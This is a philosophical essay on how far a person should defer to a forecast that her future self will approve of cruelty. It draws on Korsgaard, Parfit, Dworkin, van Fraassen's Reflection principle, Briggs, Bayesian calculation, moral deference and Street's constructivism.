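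The paradox therefore does not rule out duties to oneself, but this does not help Anna much. If releasing oneself requires calm and informed reflection, the later Anna who has found a sound argument can very likely release herself. She would fail only if something like a drug had changed her mind. And Anna has not yet found any reason to think that she took on a duty just by judging that cruelty is wrong.

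### Making laws for oneself

Christine Korsgaard offers such a reason in her theory of what it is to will anything at all. She begins *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) by asking what could make morality obligatory if no sovereign lays it down, and answers that people lay it down for themselves. O'Shea sets out the reasoning in *A Law of One's Own*. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A person who has done so can no longer simply follow the desire, so she needs a principle for choosing. She would have no reason to accept a principle from outside, so it has to be her own.

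A principle is also general. If Anna refuses to kick a dog because it would suffer, she treats its suffering as a reason, and it would still be a reason tomorrow in the same circumstances. So by willing today, she makes a law for her later self. Otherwise she would be what Korsgaard, quoted by Garnett, calls "a mere heap" of unrelated impulses, with nobody doing the choosing.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why a reflective self must decide on the basis of anything law-like, and people do seem to choose between tea and coffee without making a law. But suppose Korsgaard is right that choices that matter need one. Cohen (1996), in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law*, begins his reply to her with two arguments, both of which he finds in *Leviathan*. One is that a law you made must bind you, because denying this would contradict your own will. The other is that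 it cannot bind you, because you can change it whenever you like. Both start from the premise that you made the law but reach contradictory conclusions, so at least one is invalid.

His point about repeal removes the contradiction, because the law binds its author for as long as it stands, even though she can repeal it. So Anna would violate her own law if she were cruel this afternoon. But Omega has forecast that the later Anna will repeal the law, not that she will break it.

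Korsgaard can answer that some laws cannot be repealed. According to O'Shea, Korsgaard argues that people can act only if they value themselves under some description, such as "brother" or "philosopher". They need one because they are rational agents who must have reasons. So when they value any of these identities, they also implicitly value rational agency itself, and they cannot stop valuing it. Respect for other people is then supposed to follow. If the argument succeeds, the later Anna is wrong at least about cruelty to human beings. But she would be wrong because of what agency requires of everyone, whether or not the younger Anna had ever thought about the matter.

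O'Shea raises a dilemma for laws that agency doesn't impose. If there were already good reasons for making a particular law, those reasons are enough and the lawmaking is redundant. If there were none, the law is arbitrary. Some constructivists accept the arbitrariness. Street, in O'Shea's account, allows only formal limits. For example, a person could not consistently resolve both always to maximise profit and never to profit from unsafe working conditions. On that view, the later Anna may drop her law against cruelty as long as the rest of her attitudes fit together without it.

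### Bootstrapping

The worry about arbitrary laws is close to one that Michael Bratman raised about intentions. If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could create a reason to do anything, however foolish, just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. John Broome has likewise argued that intentions are not reasons. A man who decides to poison his neighbour, for example, has no more reason to do it than he had before.

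The objection applies at least as well to judgements. If judging that cruelty is wrong gave Anna a further reason to think so, then a man who concluded from a bad argument that the Earth is flat would gain a reason to believe it, and would gain another each time he repeated the judgement.

Decisions do sometimes give people reasons to stick to them. A person who has chosen between two equally good holidays may have already bought the tickets, and Bratman emphasises that people with limited time need settled plans. Anna might similarly have a practical reason not to reopen the question of cruelty every time she reads a clever article. But these reasons concern how she uses her time and attention, and they don't make her judgement any more likely to be true.

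So the assumption about Anna's judgement was sound: making it gives her no separate reason to stay with it. But something weaker survives. She may be required either to keep the judgement or to revise it for a reason. Let J₁ mean that she judges now that cruelty is wrong, J₂ that she still judges so later, and R that she has revised the judgement for a reason. Writing O for "rationality requires that", the weaker requirement is

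O(J₁ → (J₂ ∨ R)).

This differs from J₁ → O(J₂), which would require her to keep any judgement she had once made. The weaker formula applies to the combination of her earlier and later judgements, so she can comply by keeping the judgement or by revising it properly. Having made a judgement therefore does not by itself give her a reason to keep it. Broome has defended a similar requirement that intentions persist unless something cancels them, such as reconsidering the matter.

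The case for the requirement comes from Anna's grounds for condemning cruelty, namely that it makes helpless creatures suffer. If she later finds that she no longer condemns it and cannot say why, she ought at least to look at the question again, because the creatures still suffer and she has found no reason to discount their suffering. She has complied if she changed her mind because she learned that the creatures feel nothing or heard a good argument, but not if a drug removed her concern. If the present Anna could not understand her later grounds, the later Anna may have complied, but the present Anna has no way to check.

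The requirement to revise moral judgements only for reasons protects bad judgements as well as good ones. A bigot who loses his prejudice through a knock on the head has not revised it for a reason, but we should still welcome the change. The requirement also does not specify what counts as a reason. The altruist in Carlsmith's example, whom a novel turns into an egoist, would say that he has excellent reasons. If his word is enough, the requirement excludes very little.

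### The Russian who distrusted his later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self.

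The young man has used the law to constrain his later self, much as Ulysses used rope. The person he has bound morally is his wife. Her duty is to him, which causes trouble when, as a middle-aged landowner, he asks her to release him from the arrangement. Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, and he appears to be that person. The young man's remark about a corrupted later self is meant to prevent such a waiver. Parfit thinks the wife might understandably feel that the man who received her promise is no longer there to release her.

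A change of political opinion seems a weak reason to conclude that a man no longer exists. The landowner remembers making the arrangement, and his creditors would not accept that his debts belonged to someone else. Much of the sympathy for the young man probably comes from agreeing with him about the land. If he had been a reactionary who feared going soft, and had made his wife promise never to let him give the peasants anything, few readers would want her to hold the older man to it, even though the document and the promise would be the same.

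She would do better to ask why he has changed his mind. Perhaps he has learned that moneylenders would strip the peasants of the land within a year, and he wants to help them in some other way. Perhaps he has just grown used to the income. The young man could fairly ask himself to keep his ideals or revise them for a reason, and in the moneylender case he has done so. Unfortunately, the promise he extracted covers both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Parfit's story in connection with Schofield, who holds that a person can owe it to himself *not* to hamstring his future choices. On that view, the young man may even have wronged his later self, depending on how one weighs the interests of the two selves.

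### Advance directives

Real people face a version of the Russian's problem when they write instructions for their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. Ronald Dworkin discusses a woman called Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and seems very happy. He thinks that if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, her doctors should respect it. Rebecca Dresser thinks they should consider the interests Margo has now.

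*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) traces the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser to their views of a patient's interests. Dworkin distinguishes *experiential* interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical* interests, in having the sort of life one has good reason to want. He holds that a person's critical interests depend partly on her own convictions, and that there is value in living by them. He normally relies on her current convictions, but once she no longer has any view of her life as a whole, he relies on the views she used to hold. Dresser replies that an incompetent patient's interests depend on the capacities she still has. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients whose mental abilities are severely compromised.

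Franklin-Hall tests the dispute on less drastic cases. Mr Amato used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. Now he walks half-dressed around the common areas of his care home and doesn't mind, though his children mind on his behalf. Agnieszka Jaworska, who works within the same general approach as Dworkin, would give authority to Mr Amato's present outlook as long as he can still value things, even in a modest way, or, in her later work, as long as he can care about them. Franklin-Hall thinks the answer can differ from one value to another, and that here it depends on whether Mr Amato is answerable for no longer valuing privacy. If he can still understand what privacy meant to him and why, he may have revised his view. If he can't, he hasn't revised it, and it stands as his last authentic verdict on privacy even though he still values other things.

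That is close to the requirement to keep a judgement or revise it for a reason, but adds that only someone able to reflect on a value can revise it. This explains why Mr Amato's indifference seems to carry less weight than that of a man who joins a nudist colony after years of thought. Dresser can still ask what good it does Mr Amato to have someone fuss over his clothes, and her question has some force if he finds the fussing unpleasant. Franklin-Hall claims only that Mr Amato's former value bears on his interests, so his comfort could still matter more.

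Anna might hope that a signed directive would give her similar authority over her later self, but the later Anna can still reflect. She remembers why she condemned cruelty, can state the reasons as well as ever, and rejects them. Dworkin, Jaworska and Franklin-Hall would all give precedence to her current view on questions about her own good, unless whatever changed her mind had also damaged her ability to reflect. But whether cruelty is wrong is not a question about her own good. Anna cannot settle by directive what people may do to the weak in the way that Mr Amato's convictions can help determine whether privacy is good for him.

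### Whether a moral judgement purports to bind

A person makes a promise in order to change what she ought to do. Anna has no duty to meet a friend at noon until she promises to be there. The promise can still bind her if she later decides it was a silly idea, which is largely why people ask for promises. By contrast, when Anna judges that cruelty is wrong, she takes it to have been wrong before she thought about it. If she came to see that she had been mistaken, it would be absurd for her to say that she must still honour the judgement because she made it at thirty.

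Some philosophers hold that judging is a kind of willing, which brings it nearer to legislation. *Prescriptions and Universalizability* (Elstein 2013) defends R. M. Hare's theory, on which moral judgements are prescriptions. On Elstein's reading, to judge that a principle is correct without its depending on anything further is to will that everyone follow it, oneself included. Anna's judgement would then prescribe that everyone, including the later Anna, not be cruel, even if the later Anna has come to approve of cruelty. But it would prescribe only how she should act, and being its author would give the present Anna no special power over her, since a stranger who condemned cruelty would prescribe the same thing. Elstein also allows that people can judge incorrectly, so neither Anna could prove her view just by willing it.

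If Anna wants something with the force of a promise, she will have to make a promise. She might vow to herself never to approve of cruelty, but that would be strange, because she can't sincerely promise to find an argument unconvincing before she has heard it. A vow never to *be* cruel makes better sense, and it would be firmer still if she made it to someone else. If she promised the frightened child in her care that she would never hurt him, the later Anna would have a duty to him that she could not waive by changing her mind about cruelty.

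Anna probably already had a duty not to be cruel. If cruelty is wrong, it is wrong because of what it does to those who suffer it, and the duty not to inflict it is owed to them. The puzzle about releasing oneself therefore doesn't arise. The later Anna can repeal her own resolutions and release herself from whatever she owed her earlier self, but she can't waive the child's claim not to be hurt.

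## The later verdict as evidence of moral truth

The child's claim against being hurt protects him only if cruelty is wrong, and the later Anna denies that it is. She may be right, since she has thought about morality for years longer than the present Anna. People normally give some weight to the opinion of someone who has studied a question longer than they have. If realism is true and careful thought gives people some chance of finding moral truths, the present Anna has to decide how far Omega's forecast should move her towards the view that cruelty is permissible.

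A fact about what someone will think can be evidence on a moral question, though it does not settle the question by itself. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, describes a friend, Ulrikke, who is unusually wise and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. Someone who became convinced that relieving poverty mattered most would expect to find her at the homeless shelter. Conversely, anyone who saw her go into the shelter would have a small reason to think relieving poverty matters more than the alternatives. Omega's forecast can be evidence about cruelty in the same way, as long as Anna thinks her later opinions would respond to moral reasons.

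### The Reflection principle

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that would have Anna go all the way. Write P_now(A) for a person's present confidence in a claim A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P_later(A) for her confidence at some later time. The *Reflection principle* is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r,

where the vertical bar means "on the supposition that". If she supposes that she will later be confident of A to degree r, she should on that supposition be confident to degree r already. If she isn't sure what she will think, her present confidence should be the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she takes each to be. Let A be the claim that cruelty to the weak is permissible, and suppose Omega tells Anna that after her years of reflection she would be 95 per cent confident of it. By Reflection, she should be 95 per cent confident today.

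Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, supports the idea with the example of a weather forecaster called Piero. At six in the evening, Piero announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. A critic reads his manual and works out that, whatever data arrive overnight, Piero will have cut the figure to below 20 per cent by eight in the morning. The evening forecast is defective because Piero could have known it was too high. The example is persuasive because we assume his overnight procedure is good. If the critic had found that a prankster would tamper with the instruments overnight, the evening forecast could stand.

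Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, works out what a good procedure has to be like. A person *conditionalises* if, on learning E and nothing more, she comes to have the confidence in A that she previously had in A on the supposition of E. Briggs proves that a person should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalise and certain that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that she knows her own present opinions, accepts conditionalising as the right way to revise them, and can divide what she might learn into bodies of evidence, exactly one of which she will get. Call each of these B. She will end up with confidence r in just those cases where she learns a B for which P_now(A | B) = r, so

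P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = Σ P_now(A | B) P_now(B) / Σ P_now(B),

with both sums running over those Bs only. Every P_now(A | B) in the top line equals r, so the whole expression equals r. The later opinion is then simply the present opinion with true information added, and it would be odd not to trust it.

A person who loses evidence does not meet these conditions. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this dinner and, because she has spaghetti one night in ten, put the chance that she had it at 10 per cent. That should not make her doubt now that she is eating it. Anna could lose evidence too. If other children bullied her at school, she knows something about cruelty that the later Anna may remember only dimly after years in libraries.

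Moral claims raise a further difficulty, because the probability axioms that Briggs uses require full confidence in every necessary truth, and many philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessary if they are true at all. A reasoner who satisfied the axioms would have nothing to work out about such principles, or about arithmetic. Anna has a lot to work out, and an argument she has not heard may contain no new facts. So the proof can't assure her that her reflection is trustworthy. She has to ask how often her reflection would mislead her, much as she would with a witness.

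### When Reflection fails

In David Christensen's best-known counterexample to Reflection, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who is sure she will take it tomorrow should be 99 per cent confident today that she'll be able to fly. The drug in variant (c) would make Anna's later view just as worthless as evidence.

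Rhetoric is a less clear-cut case. Patrick Maher imagines a magician, Persi, who probably knows how a fair coin has landed and is so eloquent that he will convince his listener that he knows. In Briggs's version, the listener is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows, and if he reports heads, she will become certain of heads. Supposing this happens, her present confidence in heads should be 95 per cent, which is the 90 per cent chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10 for the chance that he guesses correctly. She should therefore trust her later opinion a good deal, but slightly less than she will trust it then.

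Briggs adds a case closer to Anna's, in which a person's standards change. Someone undecided about God is considering enrolling at William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. She expects she would probably become a theist there. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, her future theism is no evidence about whether God exists. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, she should defer to her future belief. If she expects some of each, or can't tell which to expect, she should defer only partly. Anna's reflection might similarly change what she counts as a moral reason, and she can't tell from its conclusion alone whether the change would be for better or worse.

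To cover all of these cases, Briggs replaces Reflection with

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which the person expects her later confidence to exceed what her evidence would then support. It is 0.05 for Persi's listener. In the drug case it is 0.99 minus her present confidence that she can fly, so the forecast leaves her present confidence unchanged. The formula follows from the probability axioms, so it cannot be wrong, but Anna has to supply the value of D_r herself.

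Van Fraassen does not accept that the drug refutes his principle. If the drug would leave a person unable to form considered opinions, he says, what she says under its influence doesn't express an opinion of hers, and Reflection no more applies to it than to her views after death. If she would still be in control, how she changes her mind is up to her. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism and discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. On his view, she should say that, now that she has been warned, she will take good care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than predict her conversion as she might predict grey hair.

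Anna can say the same, and she has some hope of making it true, since Omega described only what she would think if nothing disturbed her. But people can be committed to careful reasoning without being good at it, and even those who are fully in control of themselves make mistakes they cannot detect. Briggs discusses a milder defence from Green and Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* (1994), built around "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it as often as he underrates it. His errors cancel out in expectation, so he obeys Reflection. Briggs replies that most people notice faults in themselves that they suspect they can't correct, and that admitting this is not irrational. This seems right. Spohn (2023) calls the restrictions well known.

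Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose Anna ignores Omega and remains 5 per cent confident that cruelty is permissible. She sells a bookmaker a 5p ticket that pays £1 if it is. Years later she thinks the ticket is worth 95p and buys it back at that price. She has lost 90p without anyone having to establish whether cruelty is permissible. But a person who expects to take LSQ could lose money in the same way, and the sensible response is to avoid betting tomorrow rather than to believe today that she can fly. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt, which is a less serious fault than inconsistency and is sometimes justified. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that without some dubious assumptions of infallibility, a person who violates Reflection but conditionalises does not face a sure loss. Van Fraassen had stopped relying on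 the betting argument by 1995.

### What the forecast is worth

Anna can do without Reflection and estimate directly how reliable her thinking is. Suppose she begins with a confidence of 0.05 that cruelty is permissible. If it is permissible, she thinks, there is a probability of 0.9 that her reflection would lead her to that conclusion. If it isn't, there is still a probability of 0.2 that she would reach it by mistake. Bayes's theorem then gives her confidence after hearing Omega's forecast:

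(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19.

If she began equally doubtful about 1,000 moral claims, of which 50 were true and 950 false, she would come to accept 45 of the true claims and 190 of the false ones. Fewer than one in five of the 235 claims she accepted would be true.

If the probability that Anna would mistakenly conclude that cruelty is permissible were only 0.02, her confidence in that conclusion should be 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019), or about 0.70. The difference comes entirely from how seldom she reaches false conclusions. Her ability to reach true ones matters much less. If she were certain to discover that cruelty was permissible, supposing that it was, but her error rate remained 0.2, her confidence would rise only to 0.21.

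Full deference takes much more. For Anna to become 95 per cent confident today, as Reflection requires, the probability of her reaching this conclusion by mistake would have to be about one in 400. Few people could honestly claim such a low chance of error for years of moral argument. Briggs's D_r is about 0.76 with the first set of figures and about 0.25 with the second.

The figures, which include an error rate of 0.2, also imply that Anna thought all along that she had nearly a one in four chance of ending up in favour of cruelty. If she would have found that absurd, her error rate must have been lower, which makes the forecast stronger evidence for the conclusion. If Anna says "I would never come to think that unless it were true", she has less reason to dismiss Omega's news than if she had always doubted herself.

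Nobody can measure these rates. People can check Piero's forecasts by seeing whether it rains, but Anna can check her moral conclusions only against other moral judgements, her own or other people's. Historical cases give some rough guidance. *Abortion and Moral Risk* (Moller 2011) discusses John Newton, who captained slave ships and later campaigned against the trade. Newton learned no new facts in between, and he was already religious when he was a captain. He came to see the significance of what he had witnessed, which he had missed at the time, and wrote that "custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes."

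Newton's later view was the better one, so reflection without new facts can lead to moral truth. But he also held his earlier view sincerely and with full knowledge of what happened on the ships. That view wrongly permitted cruelty to people who could not resist it. Such errors have been common, so Anna has reason to use a higher error rate for this conclusion than for, say, a new view about the ethics of gossip. Moller adds that people often go wrong in abstruse moral reasoning from unusual cases and complicated principles. He compares this to a husband who bets the family farm on a share price because he thinks he has refuted every argument that it will fall. If the later Anna's case for cruelty relies on reasoning like that, 0.2 may be generous to her.

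### Whether the recoil counts

Once Anna has reached 0.19, she usually should not lower the figure again out of disgust at the conclusion. She started as low as 0.05 because cruelty struck her as plainly wrong, and most of her disgust is the same reaction to the same facts. If she treated it as new evidence, five times as likely to occur if the conclusion is false as if it is true, her confidence would fall to about 0.045, slightly below where she started. Learning that years of thought would lead her to accept the conclusion would then have left her a little more sure that it was false.

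Anna's recoil is new evidence only if it reflects something her starting confidence didn't take into account. If she had only thought about cruelty in the abstract, what Omega shows her might make her imagine, for the first time, being helpless among people who see nothing wrong with it. She would then have noticed a new consideration, and could lower her confidence because of it. But if she could have predicted exactly how she would react before meeting Omega, her reaction gives her no new evidence.

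She might instead take her recoil from the result as evidence that her reflection was unreliable. People rightly make this kind of inference all the time, although it sounds suspicious to judge reflection by whether one likes its result. Someone sitting comfortably in a room where the thermometer reads 60°C, for example, concludes that the thermometer is broken.

Suppose that Anna isn't sure what sort of process she would go through. She is 80 per cent confident that it would be sound, with an error rate of 0.02. Otherwise it would be something like a drug, which would lead her to approve of cruelty with a probability of 0.9 whether or not cruelty is permissible. A sound process would also lead her to approve with a probability of 0.9 if cruelty were permissible. Her overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.196, which is very close to the 0.2 in the first calculation. Omega's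 forecast raises her confidence that cruelty is permissible from 0.05 to about 0.19 and lowers her confidence that the process is sound from 0.80 to about 0.22.

So her conviction that cruelty is wrong counts heavily against the process, but the 0.19 already includes this effect. If she lowered her confidence in the conclusion again because the process was probably unsound, she would be counting the conviction twice.

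The calculation also shows how much Anna would gain by investigating. Her confidence that cruelty is permissible is now 0.19. It would rise to 0.70 if she found that the process was sound, and fall back to 0.05 if she found that the drug was responsible. Since 0.19 is only a weighted average of these two figures, she has good reason to find out how the change would come about before she settles on an opinion. The evidence she looks for has to be something she could recognise without first deciding who is right about cruelty.

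The reasoning becomes circular if she refuses to let any such discovery count, for example by defining a sound process as one that would never lead to approval of cruelty. Nothing Omega or anyone else told her could then change her mind, however carefully the later Anna had reasoned. She would in effect have set her confidence that cruelty is wrong at one. Some people would say that cruelty warrants this certainty, and perhaps the torture of a child for fun does. But Anna suspects that she is wrong about many moral questions, and she ought to worry that a rule like this would have protected those mistakes too.

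Even without the circular definition, the calculation can support a bad view. The eighteenth-century man who recoils from rights for women could use the same figures. If he gave a probability of 0.05 to the claim that women should have such rights, he too would conclude that the process leading him to accept it was probably unsound. His arithmetic would be correct, and the problem would be his starting probability. Updating by Bayes's theorem can't guarantee that someone who starts with a prejudice will lose it. The man would do better if he also examined the process and was willing to find it sound.

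### Being glad later

Omega might also tell Anna that she will be glad to have changed. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines whether such facts should guide a choice. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This looks like excellent reasoning. But a parent could reason in the same way about a deaf baby. If she does not choose a cochlear implant for him, his deafness will shape his character and friendships. She will love him as he is and be glad that she made that choice, so she concludes that she should not choose the implant. A fourteen-year-old could likewise conclude that she should have a baby now, because she would love the child and be glad that he existed. Harman thinks that both of these arguments are bad, and she asks how they differ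 from the one about the paper.

Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible choices, or would rest on misleading evidence. The teenage mother's love for her son, by contrast, would be reasonable, and she would not be deceived about anything. Harman suggests that the reasoning seems to rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Roughly, if a person has good reason to expect that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or to evaluate, she should prefer it now. This resembles a version of van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. According to Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015), Harman thinks that the principle for desires is false, and that predicted gladness can at most be evidence that a choice is right, not what makes it right.

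The cases differ in how reliably later gladness indicates the better choice. Harman would be glad to have worked on the paper and would presumably have regretted the film, so her gladness depends on which choice is better. Harman points out that the parent and the teenager can each predict that they will be glad *whichever* option they choose. The parent would be just as glad to have chosen the implant, because she would then love the hearing child she had raised. If gladness is as likely to follow the worse choice as the better one, predicting it should not change how confident she is in her choice.

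Howard, who does not share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, reaches a similar conclusion about choices made for other people. She takes a story from A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but he still should not have broken his legs. Howard proposes considering the attitudes the child would have in all the relevant futures, not only the one the parent has in mind. These include the future in which the son's legs were never broken, and in that future he would hardly have wished them broken.

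Anna could apply this by asking Omega for a second forecast, of how she would feel in ten years if she gave up reflecting today. She would probably be glad that she had kept her horror of cruelty. Since she would probably approve of either outcome, the later Anna's being calm and pleased to have changed is no evidence that the change was right. Harman's case of a person who joins the Army Reserves is similar. She now rather likes her laziness and her habit of challenging authority, but she would come to value the toughness and respect for authority that the army would give her. Almost any lasting change in someone's values will lead them to approve of the change.

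The later Anna's belief about cruelty may still be evidence of moral truth even though her gladness is not. A mother who had her son at fourteen can reasonably be glad she did while admitting that it would have been wiser to wait, because her love for him is a good reason to be glad but doesn't bear on whether waiting was wiser. Similarly, growing attached to a life lived in the belief that cruelty is permissible doesn't make that belief reasonable. If the later Anna's belief is reasonable, she must have other reasons for it. Harman's principle would not help Anna decide whether the belief is reasonable, because the principle applies only if she will not be in a worse position to evaluate later, and she and her later self disagree about that.

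### The later self as an adviser

Perhaps Anna should think of her later self as she would a wise friend. People often take a friend's word about what is right because the friend knows more about the situation. Anna could take her later self's word for this reason in variant (a), where the later Anna has learned that the creatures feel nothing. *Pure* moral deference is taking someone's word on the moral question itself, when both people already agree about the other facts.

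Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2009 that pure moral deference seems odd in a way that other deference does not. It is sensible for a driver to take a mechanic's word that her brakes are worn. It sounds much stranger for someone to say that she has no idea what is wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong because her friend says so. This is puzzling if there are moral truths, since some people are presumably better than others at finding them. Part of the explanation may be that moral advisers are hard to check. A mechanic's customers find out whether the brakes work, whereas someone assessing a moral adviser would need to rely on her own moral judgement.

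Alison Hills has a different objection, which would apply even to a reliable adviser. In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend has told her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know it is wrong. But Eleanor does not understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a slightly different case. Hills thinks a morally good person needs this understanding to act well, because acting well includes acting for the reasons that make the action right.

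If Anna deferred, she would immediately notice her lack of understanding, because she would believe that cruelty to the weak is permissible without knowing which cruelty, or to whom. The conclusion extends to the frightened child in her care if the later Anna's reason is that the strong owe the weak nothing, but not if it is that certain creatures feel nothing. Without knowing the reason, Anna could not tell how far the conclusion extended, so she could not safely act on it.

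David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by appealing to the people one might wrong. Suppose a person has to make a serious moral decision and knows that a friend is more likely to get it right. If she insists on using her own judgement so that she can act with understanding, she increases the risk to other people for the sake of her own moral achievement, which seems self-indulgent. One of Podgorski's cases also supports deference. An angel who knows exactly what is good and never lies brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She discovers that it contains one of two rare creatures, and her two favourite theories of value disagree about which one it would be good to release. She should clearly open the box, even though she can't tell which theory is true or which creature is inside.

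An opponent might reply that Heloise would be moved merely by the thought that something is good. Podgorski reports a similar objection from Brian Weatherson, who thinks people should care about happiness and suffering themselves, and that being guided by beliefs about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. The objection seems too harsh on someone who defers because she is afraid of hurting people. She cares about them and knows she might misjudge what she owes them.

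Enoch's argument gives Anna less reason to defer to her later self than to the angel, and not only because her later self is less reliable. It supports deferring when deferring makes wrongdoing less likely. If Omega had forecast that Anna would come to think it wrong to eat eggs, she could easily give them up today and avoid a possible wrong. But Omega has forecast that she will come to think cruelty permissible, and nobody is wronged if she needlessly refrains from something permissible. If she acted on that later verdict and it was mistaken, the weak would suffer. Even if the verdict had a 0.70 probability of being right, there would be a 30 per cent chance that she was doing something terrible. Moller argues that such a risk is itself a moral reason against acting, though other considerations can outweigh it, and it is hard to think of many that would do so here. Anna could therefore come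 to believe that her later self is probably right and still have good reason to go on treating the weak exactly as she does now.

Most of the difficulty would disappear if Omega showed Anna the arguments as well. She could then understand them and see which cases they covered, and she would need the forecast less. Luc Bovens imagines a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. He thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is not the same as having it. Briggs disagrees, provided the scientist expects the evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs seems right, since it would be strange for her to stay confident until the evidence arrives if she is sure that good evidence against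 her hypothesis is on its way. In variant (b), then, Anna should lose some confidence before she hears the argument, if she trusts herself to recognise a good one.

Once she has heard the argument, she can compare it directly with her belief about cruelty. Suppose it has ten premises, independent of one another, and she is 95 per cent confident of each. The chance that all ten are true is then only about 60 per cent, but that is still far more than the 5 per cent she gave to the conclusion. She can't keep both figures, because premises that jointly entail a conclusion cannot together be more probable than it is. She has to become less confident in the premises, less confident that cruelty is wrong, or both. Unlike the forecast alone, the argument gives her premises to examine. She can look for the weakest one and ask whether she believes it more firmly than she believes that it is wrong to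 make helpless creatures suffer.

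## Present values as the source of moral standards

Treating the later Anna as a witness or an adviser makes sense only if there is a moral truth for her to have found. Suppose that no moral facts hold independently of what people value. Anna still wants to know whether her years of reflection would improve her views or merely change them, and she needs a standard to judge by. The later Anna's standards are a poor choice, because people come to approve of almost any lasting change in their own values. Since the supposition also rules out a standard independent of what people value, Anna is left with the standards she has now.

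Anna can't begin moral reflection without already valuing something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, makes this point in his post *The Meaning of Right*. He once thought he knew nothing about morality and was ready to obey an external morality if he discovered one. He now wishes he had asked himself how, if he knew nothing, he could tell that morality was not the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". He would have rejected that rule, so he must have known something about morality. The same is true of Anna if she claims to know nothing and therefore to accept whatever reflection leads her to believe. She would not accept whatever a drug led her to believe, and she prefers reflection because she already values evidence and fair argument.

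Yudkowsky also imagines a great light in the sky announcing that pain is better than happiness and that people should kill babies. Anyone who obeyed it would still have decided for themselves to do so. Anna likewise has to judge Omega's forecast by what she already cares about.

This is a good argument that Anna must *use* her present values. But the later Anna will have to use hers too, so the argument alone gives neither of them authority over the other. A defender of present values needs to show that they do more, for instance that they make moral claims true or determine what those claims mean. Sharon Street, the philosopher Simon Blackburn and Yudkowsky each give present values a role of this kind.

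### What follows from a standpoint

Street set out her constructivism most fully in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008). Under her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, X is a reason for a person A to do Y if and only if the judgement that it is one withstands "scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

A person's *standpoint* is the whole set of her normative judgements. As Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains, a judgement withstands scrutiny if it follows from the others together with the non-moral facts. If S is Anna's standpoint, F the non-moral facts and J her judgement that cruelty is wrong, then J is correct for her if and only if

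J follows from (S without J) together with F.

On Street's view, no judgement can support itself, so each one has to be tested against the person's other judgements. A creature with only one value could not hold it correctly or incorrectly, because it would have no other values to test it against.

For Street, the rules for what "follows" come from what it is to judge at all. In Greif's example, Joe says that he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that Joe isn't really judging that he must be home, just as a "parent" with no children isn't a parent. She would not call this a moral mistake. She adds no values of her own to these rules, so an organism that valued only its own death would make no mistake in valuing it.

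People can still be wrong about their reasons in two ways. They can be wrong about the facts, like an organism that values survival but is about to eat a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. They can also hold a judgement that conflicts with their other judgements. Street's example is Alex, who enjoys smoking but badly wants to finish some projects in his seventies. By the standards of his own plans, he may be giving his health too little weight. Anna could be wrong today about cruelty in either way.

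What follows from Anna's values also differs from what she would conclude by thinking about them. Greif stresses that Street's procedure is not a psychological process, and that a person has her reasons whether or not she ever works them out. Omega forecasts only what Anna will conclude, and she might reason badly for ten years.

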